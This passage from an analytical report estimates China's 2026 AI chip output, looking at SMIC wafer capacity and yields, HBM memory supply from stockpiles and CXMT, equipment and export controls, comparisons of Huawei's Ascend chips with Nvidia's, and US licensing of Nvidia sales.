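dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*) = 106 − 26 = 80

SMIC publishes no yield for these chips. Assuming 40% of the dies work, each wafer gives 32 working dies, enough for 16 two-die accelerators. At 20,000 wafers a month, which SemiAnalysis thought ample for Ascend, SMIC would make enough dies for 320,000 accelerators a month, or about 3.8 million a year.

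Each 910C also needs 128 GB of HBM, or eight 16 GB stacks, so making 320,000 chips a month would take 2.56 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the export controls of December 2024. At that rate, the stockpile would have lasted about five months.

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model,

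yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. If 40% of 665 mm² dies work, 58% of 400 mm² dies should work on the same production line. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them for this reason. TechInsights also describes smaller dies joined by advanced packaging as the way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields.

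The table compares the 40% assumption with a more pessimistic one. To illustrate the effect of die size, Epoch AI assumed that 70% of the 137 mm² dies in a Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect rate, more than four fifths of the larger 910C dies would be defective.

| Assumption | Working 910C dies per wafer | 910Cs per wafer | Working 950 dies per wafer | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
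| 40% of 910C dies work | 32 of 80 | 16 | 82 of 143 | 41 |
| 70% of phone dies work | 14 of 80 | 7 | 50 of 143 | 25 |

Huawei gets more than twice as many chips from a wafer by switching to smaller dies, though each chip has 40% less processor silicon.

### How many advanced wafers China has

Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips differ by a factor of about three. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and added that Huawei was building its own factories. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, whose unnamed sources said in February 2026 that the whole country made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month. They said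 China aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, and some spoke of another 500,000 by 2030.

The two figures may differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimates how many wafers SMIC's machines could process, while Nikkei's sources describe output. Output would be lower if some machines were still being set up. Neither figure comes from SMIC.

Hua Hong is starting up as China's second 7-nanometre producer. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that it will reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That would be a substantial addition to the national total by Nikkei's estimate, but a very small one by SemiAnalysis's.

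Information about yield is worse. TrendForce calls SMIC's N+2, a 7-nanometre process, the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China. SMIC's denser N+3 process comes closer to 5 nanometres, and TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* lists an analysis that found it in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. A Korean press report, reposted on the forum SemiWiki in 2025, gave an expected yield of around 30% for SMIC's 5-nanometre production and a price 50% above TSMC's. This forecast came from unnamed industry sources before full production began, so it deserves little weight. Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950 and its successor both use N+3, which makes the yield of that process important.

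### Where the memory comes from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller maker in Wuhan | 240,000 |
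| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the chips use no HBM, which avoids the shortage but makes them less useful for work that moves a lot of data. The figure for these chips comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so it is closer to what Huawei hoped to ship than to an estimate of supply.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have been badly wrong before. In 2025, a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Wccftech, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Epoch AI now puts the 2025 total at 800,000. The official may have meant only chips that China could make by itself, whereas Epoch AI includes those with TSMC dies and Korean memory. For 2026, Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban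 Affairs* (2026) cites a wide range from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank: the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

#### The foreign stockpile

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million hoarded stacks went to Huawei, which comes to 166.4 million GB. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made by the end of 2025, allowing for a fifth of packages failing:

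166.4 million GB − 121.6 million GB = 44.8 million GB

This is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 would support the other 150,000 in the table.

The remainder depends heavily on the starting figure. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* summarises a SemiAnalysis estimate of 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, 12% below the first figure. With this estimate, Huawei would have begun 2026 with memory for only about 152,000 chips, almost half as many as in the first calculation. On either figure, the stockpile should be gone by about the end of 2026.

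The smuggling estimates are even weaker. Epoch AI treats unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors as sales of smuggled HBM, assumes a price of $15 per GB and calls the result speculative. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) also believe that foreign HBM still reaches China. Their SemiAnalysis study, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, describes partly assembled modules that legally enter the country, where companies can remove the memory and mount it on Chinese processors.

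#### CXMT's slow start in HBM

Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had postponed HBM3, a generation that Korean makers have already moved beyond, to the second half of 2026. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that CXMT and JHICC, a smaller memory maker, were both in the early stages of verification. In late November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, some of the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expected to be made with Chinese HBM in 2026 will probably arrive in 2027.

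Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate how many of CXMT's wafers go to HBM by combining CXMT's filings with their own model of the memory market.

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers a month | For HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Wccftech, citing the Korean outlet MK, reports a higher figure, with CXMT planning to devote 20% of its production, about 60,000 wafers, to HBM3.

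Most of the dies on these wafers don't end up in working HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the DRAM dies for HBM work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is about 25%. A stack fails if its dies crack, warp or bond badly, so taller stacks are more likely to fail. CXMT could therefore double its HBM output from the same number of wafers by raising the yield to 50%.

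A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so one that CXMT started in September 2026 will count towards Huawei's output in 2027. Epoch AI allows for this delay and for CXMT reaching 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year. These two corrections cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

The same delay helps supply in 2027. If CXMT adds wafers steadily between the dates in the table, it will have started about three and a half times as many HBM wafers for chips finished in 2027 as for those finished in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% to 70%. If CXMT's yield stays the same, Huawei would get roughly 50 million GB more Chinese HBM in 2027 than in 2026, about as much as it loses when the stockpiled memory for its 430,000 remaining 910Cs runs out. This rough calculation suggests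 that CXMT's growth in 2027 will mostly replace the stockpile.

CXMT has the money to make more HBM. Its revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But ordinary DRAM has a higher profit margin than CXMT's HBM, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits. The spending plans in CXMT's listing documents do not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to shift wafers to HBM, partly because they assume the government will press it to.

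The memory shortage has persisted through the most profitable year in CXMT's history, partly because the price of ordinary memory is high. This is some evidence against the theory that failing companies threaten the supply of AI chips.

#### Huawei's own memory

The Ascend 950 series is the first to use memory that Huawei designed, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei has revealed little about production, and Downing notes that Huawei does not name the source of its HBM. A company can design a memory stack and still depend on another company for the DRAM. Epoch AI thinks CXMT may have made a custom version for Huawei.

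In early December 2026, Huawei presented its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, and asked prospective customers to supply their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. Three months earlier, Huawei had brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the start of 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*. Huawei may have the processor ready early, but it apparently can't get enough HBM to go with it.

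Peddie also describes a custom HBM design that Huawei's researchers will present at a conference in February 2027. It has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, the newest standard. With twice as many connections, each can run at half the speed and the total bandwidth stays the same, so Huawei could get high bandwidth from slower memory. The design would not reduce the number of DRAM wafers Huawei needs for a given memory capacity.

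It might even waste some. The design joins five layers by bonding whole wafers, so the manufacturer can't leave out bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies in every layer worked, all five dies would work in only 59% of stacks (0.9⁵). Memory makers build in spare cells to repair small defects, which should make the real loss smaller.

### Packaging and testing

TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging, advanced wafers and HBM as "severely constrained". Epoch AI is more optimistic about packaging because firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Both could be right, since ordinary packaging gives a company experience and equipment, but mounting large dies and memory stacks on a shared silicon base is much harder.

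Dies are tested before packaging because a bad die also wastes the good parts packaged with it. If 40% of dies work and a factory mounted them untested, both dies would work in only 16% of packages, and the other 84% would waste good memory. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages fail even with tested parts, so each working 910C, which has eight memory stacks, uses up ten on average. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 90% would increase the number of 910Cs that could be made with the same foreign memory from 430,000 to about 484,000.

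### Who is short of what

Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. They compare capacity with design, not memory, so this does not contradict the evidence on memory. But it seems odd that Huawei has more dies than it can use if 15 companies are competing for wafers.

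The number of wafers Huawei needs may explain this. To make the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei would need about 5,500 wafers a month at the better yields in the table above, or about 11,000 at the worse ones. It would need fewer if some of the 910C dies came from its old TSMC stock. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year. If 30 million of them had a 137 mm² processor from SMIC, they would take another 7,000 or 8,000 wafers a month, bringing Huawei's total to between 12,000 and 19,000 wafers a month.

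If China has 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as SemiAnalysis estimated for 2026, more than 40,000 are left for companies other than Huawei, and memory is the only serious limit. If it has fewer than 20,000, as Nikkei's sources said, Huawei could be short of memory while its competitors are short of wafers. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, reaching that goal would show that SMIC's N+2 process can support much larger volumes than outsiders believed.

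Memory looks like a tighter limit than wafers on China's total AI chip output in 2026. Huawei makes most of the chips, and its new product comes without memory. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, attributes the September price increases at Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar to the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wafers could become the limit later, especially if CXMT's yields improve quickly or if designers respond to the memory shortage by putting more processor silicon beside each memory stack.

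### The machines behind the wafers

SMIC needs more machines to increase its wafer capacity. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reports that some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive. A machine ordered today with that delay would not be running until 2029. The national target of 100,000 advanced wafers by early 2028 therefore depends mostly on machines that the foundries already have or ordered some time ago.

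The table shows where Chinese equipment makers can help. Apart from the lithography entry, the last column covers machines that stack and join dies. Epoch AI checked these machines against the export controls.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Can China still buy the foreign machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | SMEE, not yet for advanced chips | Only older types, with restrictions |
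| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | From Tokyo Electron, not from Lam |
| Depositing films and metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura | No |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | Hwatsing | Yes |
| Bonding wafers and dies | EV Group, Besi | Naura, which showed its first hybrid bonder in March 2026 | Yes |
| Inspecting bonded layers | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | Smaller firms | Yes |

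Naura and two smaller Chinese suppliers are also developing tools to assemble stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

Lithography is the biggest gap. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and ASML can't sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), whose longer wavelength prints coarser patterns. To make finer ones, it splits a layer into several patterns and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and can misalign the patterns, so the same machines produce fewer wafers and more of the dies fail. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) says that China has partly built EUV prototypes but that they are most likely far from reliable. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese advanced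 lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030.

The machines SMIC already owns also need spare parts and trained engineers. Feith, a former US national security official who wants stricter controls, complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still supply China with components and servicing as well as machines. If SMIC relies on these companies as much as he says, a servicing ban could reduce its output within months, whereas a ban on new machines would mainly slow its growth.

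The largest Chinese equipment makers are financially healthy. Naura made a profit of about 5.6 billion yuan in 2024 and AMEC about 1.6 billion, and both have since had enough money to take over other companies. SMEE is unlisted and publishes no comparable accounts. Very little is known about the finances of the small firms that make lenses, valves and other parts. Dozens of equipment makers sell near-identical products, so some are probably losing money. But the closure of one of several similar etching companies would matter much less than the loss of the only Chinese supplier of a lithography component.

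The foreign suppliers have a strong reason to keep selling to China. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. SMIC is much more likely to lose such a supplier to a government decision than to bankruptcy.

### What scarcity does to small designers

SMIC has had almost no spare capacity in 2026. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices. *SMIC rrit fitimin e tremujorit të tretë me 123.4%* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts the figure for the third quarter at 97.3%. These figures cover all of SMIC's factories, and part of the demand came from power-management chips, controllers and specialty memory for AI systems, according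 to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). High utilisation therefore does not by itself prove a shortage of 7-nanometre wafers.

Memory has also become more expensive. In September Huawei quoted more than 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review. The Straits Times put the increase at 60%. Cambricon raised the expected price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX and Iluvatar raised prices by similar amounts.

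Suppose a small designer sells an AI card for 50,000 yuan. It costs 32,000 yuan to make, including 10,000 for wafers and 15,000 for memory. If wafer prices rise by 10% and memory prices by 50%, the cost rises to 40,500 yuan and the gross margin falls from 36% to 19%. Raising the card's price by 25%, to 62,500 yuan, would restore the margin to about 35%. Customers who can't get enough computing power may well accept the increase.

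Cash is the harder problem. To produce an order of 10,000 cards, the designer now needs 405 million yuan instead of 320 million, and it has to pay much of this about five months before it has a finished card to sell. A designer without Biren's reserves might run out of money despite having profitable orders, much as Zhixin did.

Small designers also have less influence over suppliers. According to Zhang, CXMT has signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers. Alibaba, which designs its own AI chips, owns shares in CXMT. Shortages may therefore push some small designers out of business even though their chips sell well.

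### The company China could least afford to lose

SMIC's failure would cut China's AI chip output more than any other company's. If SMIC makes the dies for all the Ascend 950s, it supplies at least 71% of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, plus the 910Cs whose dies didn't come from TSMC. It also makes advanced chips for many of Huawei's rivals. Hua Hong's several thousand wafers a month could replace only a small part of the lost output.

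The next most serious loss would be CXMT, which probably supplies the memory for up to 64% of the same 1.5 million chips, including the 750,000 without HBM. Huawei might find other suppliers for some of that slower memory, but once the foreign stockpile is gone, CXMT will be almost the only large legal source of HBM. Losing Huawei itself would be as serious in the short run, but the loss should shrink as rivals took over its wafers and memory.

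None of these companies is close to bankruptcy. SMIC made a profit of $428 million in the third quarter of 2026, and CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter. If they got into financial trouble, Beijing would almost certainly rescue them. State investors paid for 80% of the first phase of CXMT's original project and stayed invested through nearly a decade of losses, which had reached 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025. American Affairs reports that Vice Premier Ding, who oversees chip policy, strongly backs the current strategy, which centres on Huawei. When the state reorganised Tsinghua Unigroup, it kept the group's working chip businesses open, even though the group mattered less to AI than SMIC does.

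Money would not solve a loss of foreign parts and servicing. Suppose such a loss stopped half of SMIC's advanced production. If SMIC makes 60,000 advanced wafers a month, the remaining 30,000 would still cover Huawei's needs, and the supply of memory would still limit Huawei's output. If SMIC makes fewer than 20,000, it would be left with fewer than 10,000. That might not cover even Huawei's phones and AI chips, and smaller designers could lose access to SMIC's advanced production altogether.

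## How much AI computing power domestic chips provide

Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 would have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's output for the year would equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power. This unit, the H100-equivalent, compares only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, networking and software, which mostly favour Nvidia.

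### What the market shares count

Estimates of Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market range from just over half to 90%. The lower figure comes from the headline of a July 2026 DIGITIMES article, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), which names Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon as the companies gaining ground. The share in the headline could be of units, revenue or computing power.

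The 90% forecast comes from TrendForce, as reported by DIGITIMES and by Tom's Hardware in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Two months earlier, TrendForce had forecast 79% of the AI server market, as Deng reported. The August report also forecasts that shipments of high-end Chinese AI processors will grow by more than 83%. This suggests TrendForce measures market share in hardware rather than money, but the two forecasts may cover different groups of products.

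Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report, gives no sales figures for either company and says Huawei called data on Nvidia's Chinese share hard to collect. The claim is plausible for 2026, because Nvidia made no official shipments of new accelerators to China in the first half of the year, but it is weak evidence of how much computing power Ascend chips provide.

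Sources disagree about Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market even for 2025. The Chinese news site Guancha published a count of 4 million chips, with 2.2 million from Nvidia and about 1.64 million (41%) from Chinese companies, including 812,000 from Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives a similar total of 1.65 million for Chinese companies. TrendForce's figures, however, put their share at 66%.

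| Source | Foreign share in 2025 | Foreign share in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guancha | 59% | – | Chips shipped |
| TrendForce, June | 34% | 21% (forecast) | AI server market |
| TrendForce, August | – | 10% (forecast) | Probably high-end AI chips or servers |
| Bernstein, an investment bank | 40% (Nvidia only) | 8% (Nvidia only, forecast) | Unclear |
| IDC | – | 34% (Nvidia only, first half) | Cards shipped |

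IDC's figure of 34%, or about 680,000 Nvidia cards in six months, is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own account. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May that the company's Chinese share was "zero". Some of the cards IDC counted may have been old stock, weaker cards or unofficial imports, while Huang was presumably talking about official sales of data-centre chips.

Suppose China buys 100 domestic chips and 30 imported ones. Each domestic chip is a quarter as fast as an imported one and costs half as much. The next year, China buys another 100 domestic chips but blocks 20 of the 30 imports.

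| Measure | Domestic share with 30 imports | Domestic share with 10 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 77% | 91% |
| Revenue | 63% | 83% |
| Computing power | 45% | 71% |

The domestic companies made no more chips in the second year than in the first, but their share rose by every measure. The buyers' new computing power fell by 36%, from the equivalent of 55 imported chips to 35. A forecast of a 90% domestic share could therefore reflect fast growth in domestic production, blocked imports or both.

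Huawei's Ascend 910C is faster than Nvidia's reduced H20, with about 80% of the H100's peak speed compared with only about 15% for the H20. If many of Nvidia's 2.2 million chips in 2025 were H20s, Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the computing power that year. The H20 was still useful for running trained models because of its fast memory.

### Ascend against Nvidia

The table shows peak speed with 4-bit numbers, which many trained models can use, in PFLOPS (quadrillions of operations a second). The figures for the Ascend 960 and 970 assume that Huawei keeps its promise to double computing power with each generation. Rubin's speed follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's lead will reach 17.5 times next year.

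| Chip | Availability | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | About 4 | – |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | About 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | Now | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | About 35 | 22 |

With 8-bit numbers, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's totals imply that the 950 has less peak computing power than the 910C, about 0.5 H100-equivalents compared with 0.8, partly because its dies are smaller. But unlike the 910C, the 950 can use 8-bit numbers efficiently, so this comparison understates its relative performance for some work.

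Memory bandwidth matters most when a model writes its answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each one. At 100 GB per read, a 950PR can do this at most 16 times a second, a 950DT 40 times and a B300 80 times. Processing the user's prompt takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic, so Huawei sells the 950PR for that stage.

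Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 would deliver 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same bandwidth per dollar. But in September Huawei quoted customers more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, which is over $35,000. At $35,000, the B300 would deliver almost six times as much arithmetic per dollar. The comparison is theoretical for most Chinese buyers because they can't legally import a B300.

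Huawei will struggle to close the gap with better manufacturing. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Rubin fits about 224 million. Most of the fourfold improvement that Huawei plans between the 950 and the 970 therefore has to come from putting more silicon in each package, and larger packages are more likely to fail.

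In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that a partly stacked phone chip in 2026 had 54% more transistors per unit of area and used 41% less power. But a large AI chip produces far more heat than a phone chip, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked AI chip.

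### What clusters can make up for

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them, a strategy Xu described to reporters (Caixin Global, *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia*, 2025). Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips in one rack. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's but used 3.9 times as much electricity. That is about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

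The newer chips show the same trade-off. By peak speed, it takes 486 Ascend 950s to match 72 B300s. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the Ascends would cost $9.7 million and the B300s $2.9 million, before the networking equipment. The number also depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that a system achieves in real work:

useful computing power = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

If the Nvidia system reaches 40% utilisation and the Huawei system 30%, Huawei needs 648 chips instead of 486. Utilisation usually falls as a system grows, because chips spend more time waiting for data from each other.

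Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei's figure of 1 TB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach distant chips more slowly. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, but the speed falls to a ninth once data leaves the rack.

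Mixture-of-experts models suit Huawei's design. Such a model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Huawei can spread these networks over hundreds of chips, so that each chip holds and runs only a small part of the model. If the software keeps most of the traffic local, the weakness of each chip matters less.

Large systems also break down more often. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a system with 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours. A training run can restart from a saved copy, but it loses the work done since the last save. Optical links and switches can also fail, and they add to the system's power use.

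Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times, thinks better systems are narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI agrees that systems are probably Huawei's strongest area but notes that Huawei doesn't publish the network measurements needed to test its claims. A large cluster can give a Chinese developer enough computing power for a particular job, but it doesn't increase the national total, because its chips are unavailable for other work.

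### Which models use domestic chips

Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, and weaker software can greatly reduce a chip's performance. In SemiAnalysis tests that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that develops some of China's best-known AI models, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a software fault in one of them can stop or spoil the run.

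DeepSeek now relies much more on Huawei to run its models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek has also released tools that help other developers use Ascend chips, and Huawei has made the 950 easier to program for people used to Nvidia's chips.

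Training on domestic chips is possible. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its 718-billion-parameter language model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Beijing developer Zhipu announced an image model trained entirely on Ascend chips. But leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running them. Domestic chips can therefore have a high market share while developers depend heavily on Nvidia for the most demanding work.

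Developers have complained about shortages for years. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having less computing power for training than its foreign rivals. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Huawei can't yet make up the shortage, and Xu admits that it lacks the production capacity to meet demand even in China.

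### The rules on Nvidia sales

Chinese companies need permission from both the US and Chinese governments to import Nvidia's better chips. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, has reviewed applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case. Before that, its default was to refuse them. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

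| Computing power | US rule | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| B300 and other Blackwell chips | No sales to China | – |
| H200 | Case-by-case licences; sales limited to half the US volume | Case-by-case import licences; most chips must stay outside the mainland |
| H20 and other weaker chips | Case-by-case licences | Officials have discouraged purchases |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Data centres need a licence above a size limit | No ban reported |

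The US licence conditions require an American laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, and they incur a 25% tariff on the way.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each may buy up to 100,000, but Beijing requires most of the chips to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in *Nvidia stops shipping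 US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost about $18 billion at that price, so Nvidia had probably not recorded most of them as sales in that quarter.

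Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, from operators such as Megaspeed in Southeast Asia, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes. Under the US rule of November 2026, a data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites.

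Existing services have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule may still change. It is open for public comment until January, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing it. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, and the two governments have until 10 January to extend their trade truce, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

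### How much China adds in a year

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including rented chips abroad, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese AI companies seem to need, also came to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck.

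Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips provided 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, or roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million. The 0.8 million difference from ChinaTalk's total is a very rough guide to how much China rented abroad, since the two organisations used different methods. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide, which is enough to cover that difference.

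Official Chinese figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total equal to about 800,000 H100s in June 2025. IDC expected it to reach the equivalent of just over 1 million by the end of that year. The official total probably excludes most smuggled chips and all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The next table estimates how much AI computing power China added in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic AI computing power, so Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents imply a national output of 1.1 million. The estimate for smuggling is the yearly average since US controls began in late 2022. The estimate for rented chips is based on little more than a guess that China's rented capacity grew by half.

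| Source | Added in 2026 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 1.1 million |
| Licensed H200s | About 0.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | About 0.2 million |
| Chips rented abroad | About 0.4 million |
| **Total** | **About 1.8 million** |

Domestic output may be somewhat higher. Huawei shipped about half of the Chinese-designed chips in 2025, so it would have 80% of the computing power only if its chips were on average four times as powerful as the others. If they were twice as powerful, domestic output in 2026 would be about 1.3 million. The table also leaves out any of IDC's 680,000 Nvidia cards that were neither smuggled nor licensed H200s.

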